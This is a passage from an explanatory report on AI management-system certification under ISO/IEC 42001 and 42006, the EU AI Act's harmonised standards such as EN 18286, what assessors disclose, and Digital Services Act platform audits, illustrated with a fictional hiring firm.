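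Every surveillance audit covers certain subjects, including internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the AI systems. If applicants had complained about the ranking program, the auditors should look at how the firm responded. After serious complaints, the certification body can audit the firm at short notice or unannounced.

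Between audits, the firm must report matters that could affect the management system, such as a new owner or a major change in its processes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't list a new version of a product among its examples. If its procedures stayed the same, the firm could probably replace its ranking model without having to report it until the next audit. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, by contrast, a provider must report any change to the AI system that could affect compliance.

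If the firm persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate. Most suspensions should last no more than six months. After that, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

In the third year, the certification body conducts a recertification audit of the whole management system, including its record since the last certification. Before the certificate expires, the body must complete this audit and verify that any major nonconformities have been corrected. Otherwise, the certificate lapses, though the body can restore it within six months once the remaining work is done.

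### What ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires of every certification body

ISO/IEC 17021-1 mostly covers impartiality, competence and procedure. Its ban on consultancy is similar to the one for notified bodies but more detailed. Neither a certification body nor any company it controls may offer advice on management systems. A certification body must also wait at least two years after carrying out internal audits on a system before certifying it. The same waiting period applies to individual auditors who have advised the client.

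The certification body must not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper if the client hires a particular consultant. It must also show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, even though its clients pay it. The standard largely leaves the method to the certification body, but requires it to analyse its conflicts of interest and consult a balanced group of interested parties, such as clients, their customers and consumer organisations.

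The certification body must have a qualified evaluator watch each new auditor at work to check their competence. It must then monitor auditors by reading their reports, collecting feedback and observing them on site from time to time.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also restricts advertising. The hiring firm may announce that it has a certified AI management system, but it may not put the certification mark on the ranking program or imply that anyone has certified the program itself. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

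### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1. One addition, on conflicts of interest, bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The body can't, for example, act as a client's external data protection officer. It may teach public courses with generic content and make a preliminary visit to determine the scope and the client's readiness. It may not call an internal audit an "inspection" to get around the rules.

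ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids certification bodies from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to other organisations, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows under certain conditions. Certification bodies can still hire individual freelance auditors. Their insurance or other financial cover must be in proportion to their clients' turnover.

Most of the additions concern competence. The table summarises the minimum criteria for auditors, as NABCB reproduces them.

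| Criterion | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Education | Professional education or training equivalent to university level |
| Work experience | Four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of AI-related work |
| Training | 24 hours, including audits of AI management systems |
| Audit experience | Ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years, under supervision |
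| Additional experience for team leaders | An active part in all stages of three management system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits |

Every auditor must understand basic AI concepts, the AI life cycle, ISO/IEC 42001 and the client's sector. The more specialised knowledge can be spread across the team, and includes algorithms and machine learning, data quality, bias, impact assessment and all the Annex A controls. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. If the ranking program had rejected every applicant over 60, the auditors should be able to find out whether the fault lay in the choice of data, the testing or the handling of complaints.

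The certification body has to set further criteria for each technical area. The final draft of the standard defines a technical area by the type of AI (such as image recognition), its application (such as fraud detection), or both. An audit of the hiring firm would require knowledge of language processing and recruitment.

These criteria should exclude auditors who know nothing about AI, but they are modest. A year "related to AI systems" could mean a year of writing AI policies, and auditors need not have built or tested a model. The team must know about bias, but the certification body writes its own criteria for how deep that knowledge must be. An outside technical expert can fill gaps, though an auditor must accompany the expert and remains responsible for the findings.

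Experienced team leaders are scarce because the field is new. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore lets team leaders qualify with three information security audits instead of ISO/IEC 42001 audits for up to two years after the year of publication, which appears to mean until the end of 2027. Until then, someone who has never audited an AI management system may lead the hiring firm's audit. Much of the work is similar, since both kinds of audit involve risk assessments and statements of applicability, but experience with passwords and backups doesn't help much in judging whether a firm understands what its program does to applicants.

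### Why a certificate can be valid without a bias test

Suppose the hiring firm's impact assessment identifies unfair rejection as a possible harm. The firm rates the risk as moderate because a recruiter makes the final decision. It removes names and photographs from CVs, trains recruiters not to rely on the ranking alone, and reviews complaints. It validates each release by measuring how often the program's ten highest-ranked applicants match experienced recruiters' choices, but it never compares results by sex, age or ethnic group.

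The auditors find an impact assessment, a risk rating, matching controls and tests carried out as planned, all of which can conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The hiring program may still disadvantage women, perhaps because it has learned to prefer uninterrupted careers. The firm's own test could hide this problem if it compares the program's choices with those of recruiters who share the preference, because the program would score well by imitating them.

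A more demanding audit team could record a nonconformity, arguing that removing names does not address the harm the firm itself identified. One objective of an audit under ISO/IEC 42006 is to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls, based on its risk assessment. But ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause that requires a bias test for hiring software, so the firm could dispute the finding, and another team might accept the same controls.

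If the firm did test for bias, the auditors would check that competent staff carried out the test and that somebody acted on the result. They would not have to repeat the test or decide whether a gap of five percentage points between men and women was too large. The certificate also would not show that the program complies with discrimination law, because a management system audit is not an audit of legal compliance, as ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes.

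### The case for auditing processes

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages all the AI it builds, buys or deploys, rather than a single tool. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, defends this approach for the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certification bodies. She argues that the required policies, roles, risk controls and continual improvement support consistent results over time. That would help with products that change often.

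The hiring firm releases 14 versions of its program a year. A good internal procedure would require testing each one, while an outside laboratory might test only one a year. A laboratory test also doesn't show who would respond if applicants reported a problem, or whether that person could withdraw the program.

This is a good reason to audit processes, but only if the process includes the right test. The hiring firm would measure agreement with recruiters 14 times a year and learn nothing about bias. An audit of the process can establish that the firm repeats its test reliably, but the quality of the test depends on the firm and, to a lesser extent, on how critical the auditors are.

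The Standards Council's pilot project suggests a way to combine audits of AI management systems with reviews of individual AI products. It ran both side by side to see how the controls related to evidence from the products. According to Sartoretto, a key lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general. For higher-risk uses, she recommends pairing it with a sector scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety programmes do. A recruitment scheme could require the firm to report, for every release, what share of men and what share of women reach the top ten, and specify how many applications the test must include.

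According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can include an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and reuse its results to avoid duplicating work. The product assessor would have to test the ranking program itself if the scheme required it.

### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

A certification body can issue ISO certificates without being accredited. Accreditation means that an outside body has checked that the certification body meets ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, by now, usually ISO/IEC 42006. An unaccredited body may follow the same rules without that check.

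The hiring firm might receive two offers, one from an accredited body for nine days' work and one from an unaccredited body for a two-day remote review. The second may be much cheaper, and its certificate could look much the same to a customer who doesn't know to look for the accreditation body's name or symbol.

Sartoretto quotes a warning about such low-cost offers from Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certification body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 in Canada. BSI, the UK's national standards body, says ISO/IEC 42006 should protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. MHM and BSI both sell accredited certification, so they have a commercial interest. Their argument is still sound up to a point, but ISO/IEC 42006 binds only providers that seek accreditation or choose to follow it, so it can't keep unaccredited providers out of the market.

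India's NABCB decided in its *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) not to divide accreditation by sector. A certification body it accredits can therefore audit AI in recruitment, medicine or banking without a separate approval for each, provided the body's own procedures ensure that the audit team knows the field. The AI Act's codes for notified bodies define much narrower scopes.

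National accreditation bodies recognise each other's work through an international arrangement, so a certificate from one country can be accepted in another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement for certification until the end of 2025. A new organisation has taken it over and existing recognition continues, according to *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body for laboratories.

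### Is there a deadline for ISO/IEC 42006?

Accredited certification began before the rules for AI auditors were final. ANAB, a US accreditation body, launched its programme in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets those rules, came out 18 months later. An accredited certification body could therefore have issued early certificates before anyone had assessed it against the final competence criteria.

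There appears to be no common international deadline for switching to ISO/IEC 42006. IAF's *GA Resolutions* list the unfinished work that it passed on to its successor, which includes transition rules for ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 17024 but none for ISO/IEC 42006. The accreditation bodies have set their own rules:

- **Canada.** The Standards Council accredited MHM Advisory against the draft. In September 2025 it was moving MHM to the final text and planned to assess all new applicants against that text.
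- **India.** NABCB applied the draft only until ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Its checklist of April 2026 uses the final version.
- **United States.** ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists the 2025 edition among the requirements for accreditation.

In the UK, BSI says certification bodies must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 for accredited work. A customer with an older certificate can ask which edition of the standard the accreditation body used when it last assessed the auditor. Certificates run for three years, so all those issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published will have come up for renewal by the end of 2028.

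### Other ISO standards on AI

A standard is suitable for certification if it contains requirements that an auditor can compare with evidence. Many AI standards only give advice or define terms. Auditors must be familiar with several of these, but a company can't fail an ISO/IEC 42001 audit merely for choosing a method other than the ones they recommend.

| Standard | Subject | Role |
|---|---|---|
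| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Organisations can obtain a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Accreditation bodies use it to assess certification bodies |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | AI impact assessment | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risk management | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terminology | Definitions |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Technical report, for information only |
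| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | Management of data quality for machine learning | Contains requirements, but is not a full management system standard |

A product certification scheme could turn some of this material into requirements, such as an impact assessment that follows ISO/IEC 42005. An assessor could then check whether the hiring firm had carried one out. The certificate would refer to the scheme's requirements, so a vendor that simply advertises "ISO/IEC 42005 certification" should be able to say who wrote the criteria and what the assessor checked.

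## Whether an ISO certificate counts under the AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no legal effect under the AI Act, so a company that holds one gets no presumption of conformity and still has to complete the assessment that the Act requires. The standard EN 18286, which describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, does have legal effect. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

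Suppose the fictional hiring firm has its ISO certificate. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so from 2 December 2027 the firm must also comply with Article 17 and with the requirements for the program itself. It can reuse much of its ISO work, but it has to add evidence about the program and fulfil duties towards the authorities.

### How a standard gains legal effect

Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow harmonised standards. Two associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them for the AI Act. The process has five steps:

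1. The Commission sends a formal request. It did so for AI in 2023 and replaced the request in 2025 to match the final Act.
2. Experts write a draft. For AI, they sit on JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
3. The national standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. A second vote on the revised text normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act and the request.
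5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption begins only then.

For EN 18286, this took two years from the start of the project. *prEN 18286*, by the standards expert Adam Leon Smith, dates the project's approval to October 2024. Public comment opened on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records its citation three months later. The steps from public comment to citation took almost a year. At that pace, another standard would have to reach public comment by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the first high-risk duties begin.

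The European Commission can influence a draft standard but does not write it. In February 2026 it said that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain the law and point out problems early. In a trial review of all the drafts in February 2025, about a dozen officials found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

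The Commission uses a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the final review. For example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to leave accuracy thresholds to providers. If it does, the requirement to leave no room for arbitrary choices may be hard to meet for accuracy.

After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

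### Which AI Act standards are ready

Nannini and colleagues list seven main standards. The table shows their status on 21 October 2026, when EPRS last updated its timeline. The letters "prEN" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
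| prEN 18283 | Management of bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

In early 2026, none of the six unfinished standards had reached public comment, and confidentiality rules kept outsiders from seeing the drafts. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish them by the end of 2026. To save time, they decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive first vote, so national standards bodies lose the chance to vote on the text revised after public comment.

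A provider of biometric systems cannot avoid a notified body by applying EN 18286 alone, because that option depends on standards for Articles 9 to 15. In February 2026 the European Commission was considering guidance to fill the gap in standards and was not planning to write common specifications. Guidance could help providers but would not create a presumption of conformity.

It is also legally uncertain whether EN 18286 can create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. In its 2025 request, the European Commission describes the presumption under Article 40 as covering Articles 9 to 15, a range that excludes Article 17. But the Commission later considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could create a presumption for Article 17, so it evidently believes that a standard can do this. A notified body would have little reason to disagree, though only a court could settle the question.

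### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" between the two management systems in their concept of risk and overall objective.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's goals. A hiring firm, for example, may want to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. The AI Act instead addresses harm to people, such as wrongly rejected applicants, even if they never complain and cost the firm nothing.

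The Commission's brief explanation overstates the difference between the two approaches. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, and a careful company could set criteria as strict as the Act's. But a presumption of conformity would benefit every company that follows the standard, including those that set lenient criteria.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 of the AI Act | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
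| Object | The organisation's management of AI, within a scope it proposes | The provider's quality management system, which must ensure that each high-risk system complies | A quality management system designed to meet Article 17 |
| Whose risks count | The organisation's, with an assessment of effects on other people | Those of people whose health, safety or rights the system could harm | The same people as under the Act |
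| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The organisation | The law in general terms; the provider applies it, and authorities can disagree | The same as under the Act |
| Duties after sale | Monitor, handle problems and improve the management system | Also monitor each system under a plan and report serious incidents to authorities | Procedures for the duties in Article 17 |
| Legal effect under the Act | None | Binding once the high-risk duties start | Voluntary, but cited for a presumption of conformity |

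CMS reports that the draft of EN 18286 redefined "quality" as complying with the law and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In ordinary quality management, the word largely means satisfying customers. The difference matters for the hiring firm because its customers are employers, who might be satisfied with a program that treats applicants unfairly.

### What a certified company can reuse

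The hiring firm does not have to build a second management system. According to CMS, companies can integrate the requirements of EN 18286 into an existing quality system for a sector such as medical devices, as long as they include all of the standard's controls. The firm could similarly extend its ISO/IEC 42001 system. The table shows how much of EN 18286 its existing work would cover.

| Existing ISO work | Use under the AI Act | What the firm must add |
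|---|---|---|
| AI policy and list of responsibilities | Shows who is accountable | A strategy for complying with the Act, and a responsible person for every subject in Article 17 |
| AI impact assessment | Helps to identify risks under Article 9 | Measures against each risk, tests of those measures, and a judgement on the remaining risk |
| Records of training data | Part of the evidence for Article 10 | An examination of the data for bias and gaps |
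| Tests of each release | Part of the technical documentation | Metrics and thresholds set in advance, and accuracy figures for relevant groups of applicants |
| Handling of complaints | Part of monitoring after sale | A monitoring plan for the program and a procedure for reporting serious incidents |
| Internal audits | Show whether staff follow the procedures | Checks against Article 17 as well as the ISO standard |

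The firm's biggest task is to test the program for bias. Its ISO certificate did not require such a test, but the firm could hardly show compliance with Articles 10 and 15 without one. If the firm found that the program disadvantaged women, it might have to retrain the program, and improving the management system would not be a substitute.

Some of the Act's duties have no real equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001. The firm must complete the technical documentation, carry out internal control, sign an EU declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the program in the EU database. It must also check whether the scope of its ISO certificate covers everyone involved. For instance, a sales team left out of the certificate could still change the program's intended purpose by promising customers new uses.

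The firm can comply with EN 18286 without buying another certificate. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, explains that the presumption of conformity applies to AI systems developed in accordance with a cited standard. The firm can apply the standard itself because recruitment software falls under the Act's internal control procedure.

A firm can also lawfully keep ISO/IEC 42001 as its main framework and ignore EN 18286, but it would then have to explain how it meets each part of Article 17 by other means. If an authority investigated, the certificate would be evidence that auditors had seen working procedures, but the firm would still have to show that those procedures satisfied the Act. For a company that needs a notified body, such as the helpline company, an ISO audit report might help the assessor navigate the documents. The assessor would still have to reach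 its own conclusion on all thirteen subjects.

### Should the EU rely on international standards?

One argument for international standards is cost, since a company that sells hiring software in Canada, India and the EU would prefer to run one management system and pay for one audit. Certification bodies already offer accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audits, while auditors are only beginning to work with EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 also came out earlier, in 2023, so companies could have used it to prepare for Article 17 while CEN and CENELEC were still drafting their own standard.

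Separate regional standards can also hinder trade. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on existing international standards, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Commission's finding on ISO/IEC 42001 resembles this exception because it concerns what the standard is designed to protect.

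The cost argument is weaker for a company that already has an ISO system, since it pays only for additions to that system. The Act itself requires many of these additions, such as bias tests and incident reports, so the company would need them even if the Commission had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17.

Europe still uses some international standards. Nannini and colleagues list two joint projects with ISO and the IEC among the supporting standards, one on logging (prEN ISO/IEC 24970) and one on evaluating language processing (prEN ISO/IEC 23282). Using international standards for such methods is sensible. A method for recording events can work in any country, but a standard that lets a company choose how much risk is acceptable is a poor basis for a law that protects other people from that company.

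### The dispute over private standard-setting

A European standard can better match the AI Act's aims, but private organisations still write it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. The group argued that the standards affect fundamental rights and have legal effects, so the public should know who writes them and whom the writers represent. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group also said that big technology companies dominate the process.

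Little public evidence exists to test that last claim. On the platform that JTC 21 uses, the European Commission could see only which national standards body had appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent.

The Commission pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because "independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, and a count of members does not show who attends most meetings or writes most of the text. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

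The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that standards need people who know how to build and test AI, and that companies are the main users of standards. Other interests also take part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. EU grants help pay for this work. The trade unions receive an average of €366,000 a year for all their standardisation work, not just AI. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, helped draft EN 18286 and supports the result. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, ANEC says the standard will bring stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI.

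Another objection is that people have to pay to read the standards. Germany's standards body, DIN, sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). If all seven main standards cost that much, the full set would cost about €1,050. A software company can afford that, but a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the hiring firm should have tested may not be able to.

The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed the problem in March 2024. In a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested. The European Commission reads the judgment as applying to standards only once they have been cited. On that reading, people should now be able to get EN 18286 from the Commission on request. They would not be able to get the six unfinished standards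 or the minutes of the meetings that shape them, so the public would see the complete rules only after the main decisions had been made.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed the need for openness when private bodies design measures central to EU law, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage it. Her suggestions are not binding, so JTC 21 can finish the remaining standards under its present confidentiality rules.

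## What assessors report and who can read it

An assessor normally sends its full findings only to the company it assessed. Under the AI Act, anyone will be able to use an EU database to look up the certificates for biometric systems outside policing and border control, but not the reports behind them. Outsiders who ask about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can learn little beyond its scope and whether it is still valid. By contrast, another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish their yearly audits.

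### What the provider receives

If the helpline software passes, the notified body gives the company a certificate along with its reasoned decisions. According to Annex VII, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the certificate must include:

- the provider's name and address
- the conclusions of the examination
- any conditions for the certificate's validity
- the data needed to identify the AI system

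The certificate and its annexes must also contain all relevant information for evaluating the system's conformity. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, so one notified body might write that the software detected 60% of the angry callers in a test of 10,000 calls and that nobody tested it on callers over 80. Another might write only that the software meets Articles 9 to 15.

Under Article 44, a certificate is valid for up to four years for the uses in Annex III and up to five for AI in Annex I products. The provider can have it extended for further periods of up to the same length, but only after a reassessment. A supplement issued to approve a software change is valid only as long as the certificate is.

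A notified body that suspends, restricts or withdraws a certificate must give reasons and act proportionately. If the helpline software failed only on calls in Spanish, for example, the body might restrict the certificate to other languages. The Article 44 appeal procedure extends to decisions "on conformity certificates issued". This wording could allow outsiders to challenge a certificate, but the Act doesn't specify who may appeal, and an outsider would not have seen the reasons for the decision.

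### What authorities and other assessors learn

Article 45 requires a notified body to report its certificates, supplements and approvals to the notifying authority, along with any refusal, restriction, suspension or withdrawal. It must tell other notified bodies about its negative decisions, and about positive ones only if they ask. Bodies that assess the same types of AI must also share relevant information about the problems behind negative results.

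These notices make it harder for the helpline company to take a rejected file to a second laboratory without mentioning the first. The company may still apply again, and the second laboratory could honestly disagree with the first.

The notifying authority supervises assessors, not products. The market surveillance authority can order a product off the market, but Article 45 does not require notified bodies to send it their decisions, so it may have to ask for them. No one has to publish a refusal either, so a bank comparing two vendors could not find out from official sources that one of them had failed twice before it passed.

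### The provider's declaration

The provider writes the EU declaration of conformity itself, and by doing so takes responsibility for the system's compliance, even if a notified body has approved the system. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years and give the authorities a copy on request. If other EU laws also require a declaration for the product, one document covers them all.

Annex V requires the provider to identify the system and list the harmonised standards it relies on. If a notified body took part, the provider must also name that body, describe the procedure and identify the certificate. If the system processes personal data, the provider must declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. The notified body does not assess this data protection statement as such, so it is not an audited result.

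A buyer learns less from the CE mark. When a provider advertises that its system meets the requirements for CE marking, the advertising must also include the number of any notified body that took part.

### What the public will see in the EU database

Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database before sale, and Annex VIII lists what they must enter. The table compares the helpline software, the CV-ranking program, and a program that only converts CVs into a uniform format. The provider of this last program has claimed an exemption from the high-risk category.

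| Information in the public entry | Helpline software | CV-ranking program | Exempt CV converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, purpose and current status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and how the system works, in brief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy of the certificate, its expiry date and the notified body | Yes | No certificate exists | No certificate exists |
| Declaration of conformity | Yes | Yes | No |
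| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exemption claimed | – | – | The condition, without the reasons |

The most informative document in an entry may be the instructions for use. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to include the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. A researcher could therefore find error rates in the database, but they would be the provider's own figures, and no outside body will have checked those for the ranking program.

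The certificate could provide an independent view of the helpline software, depending on how much the notified body wrote in it. Annex VIII requires a scanned copy of the certificate but does not mention the certificate's annexes, so a provider might leave them out, although they are the most detailed part.

The European Union's 2026 amendment reduced what the public can learn about exempt systems. The original Act required a short summary of why the provider considered its system exempt and a list of the countries where it sold the system. The amendment deleted both requirements to cut costs. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but a rejected applicant who suspects the system was misclassified will see only the name of the exemption.

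The database also does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as diagnostic software, or AI for critical infrastructure, which providers register at national level. Providers have to keep their own entries up to date, so if a notified body withdraws the helpline certificate, the old copy could stay online until the company replaces it.

### Police and border systems

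Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers also enter less information there. Article 49(4) doesn't require the description of the system's data and logic, the declaration of conformity, or the certificate and its details. An authority reading the entry for a face recognition program therefore can't tell from it whether a notified body was involved.

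If a police or immigration authority developed the system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Market surveillance authority staff with the right security clearance can read or copy it there. The AI Act provides no public substitute for this documentation, although these systems can affect a person's liberty or right to stay in a country.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit leaves on paper

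After each audit, the certification body gives the client a written report. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the report covers the scope and dates of the audit, the findings with references to the evidence, any unresolved issues, and a conclusion on whether the management system meets the standard. In the hiring firm's report, the auditors might write that they examined three of the firm's 14 releases and found that one had gone out without a signature.

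None of this appears on the certificate, which names the firm, its locations, the standard, the scope, the dates and the certification body. A customer should read the scope closely, because a certificate for "development, sale and support of the ranking program" covers the people who build the product, while one for "AI governance at head office" may not.

The certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid and what it covers, except in rare cases where the client has a reason, such as security, to restrict this information. It must keep other information about the client confidential unless the client agrees to its disclosure or the law requires it. Outsiders therefore have no right to see the statement of applicability or the nonconformities.

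The client is free to share both. A large employer could refuse to buy the ranking program until it sees the statement of applicability, which would show whether the firm had excluded any controls on data or impact assessment. The employer could also ask for the list of nonconformities, including any minor ones still open, but a job applicant doesn't have the bargaining power to insist on seeing either document.

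### What each reader can learn

| Reader | From an AI Act assessment | From an ISO/IEC 42001 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The technical documentation and data sets and, on a reasoned request, the source code | Nothing automatically, though it can ask the company for the report during an investigation |
| Business customer | The public database entry, and whatever else the contract provides for | The certificate's scope and status, and whatever else the contract provides for |
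| Affected person | The public database entry and, after some decisions, an explanation | The certificate's scope and status |
| Researcher | All public database entries, in machine-readable form | The scope and status of any certificate they ask about |

Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer that used the ranking program to explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it probably does not extend to a bank customer whom the helpline software passed to a senior agent. Neither person can demand the results of an assessment.

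People affected by an AI system can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can examine the evidence on their behalf. If the documents do not settle whether the system discriminates, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a test under Article 77. The equality body must keep what it obtains confidential, so even a successful complaint may not make the error rates public.

### Why assessors keep findings confidential

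Article 78 requires authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, security interests, legal proceedings and the effectiveness of audits. For the helpline software, disclosure could let a competitor copy the company's method of labelling calls. A report on which altered recordings fooled the software would help somebody fool it again, and releasing the test data would expose real customers' voices. If the notified body published its own test calls, the next provider could train on them and pass without having a better product.

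Confidentiality can also make an audit more thorough, because a firm might show its ISO auditors less if it expected its mistakes to become public.

These are good reasons to withhold code, recordings and test questions. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a table of error rates or a list of the requirements that a system failed at first, which would reveal little about how it works. Article 78 allows official warnings and refers to the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which protect people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. But it doesn't require a public summary, so by default none is published.

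### The published audits of large online platforms

By contrast, EU law requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish their audit reports. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires their providers to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Providers may remove confidential information from the published reports, and they must also publish a response to the auditor's recommendations.

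KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all the work in the first round of Digital Services Act audits, in late 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation. A delegated regulation of 2024, whose text Eurlexa reproduces, defines the options:

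- **Positive.** The auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments.** The platform complied, but the auditor comments on the benchmarks it used or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion.
- **Negative.** The auditor concludes that the platform did not comply.

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why, according to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. An AI Act certificate is not guaranteed to include such recommendations or explanations.

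For example, the audit of the Google Play app store that Google (2025) published begins with a summary that marks each paragraph of the law as in compliance, partly in compliance or not in compliance. The summary also separates problems that Google has fixed from those it has not, and lists the paragraphs that did not apply.

### What the published opinions mean

Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that 18 of the 19 audits in the first round, all except Wikipedia's, contained negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 of 21 platforms received a negative overall opinion. But KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, found that only 11% of the individual opinions were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. The figures are compatible because a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A public register that showed only the overall result would therefore make nearly every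 platform look the same.

Positive opinions need to be read just as carefully. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) examined audits of the DSA's central duties to assess and reduce risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Most first-round opinions on these duties were positive, and only the platform X received negative ones. However, the auditors mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process, linked its risks to countermeasures and kept its paperwork in order. A platform could pass with a well-documented assessment that underestimated the danger, much as the hiring firm could obtain its ISO certificate without a bias test. Auditors also declined to give an opinion in four cases where the Commission was already investigating the provider.

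Two positive opinions may not mean the same thing, because each platform sets the benchmarks for its own compliance. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* found that platforms had interpreted terms in the law differently, which led to significant variation. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's audit of TikTok, focusing on rules about algorithms, such as the ones that recommend posts. It found inconsistent methods and too little technical depth.

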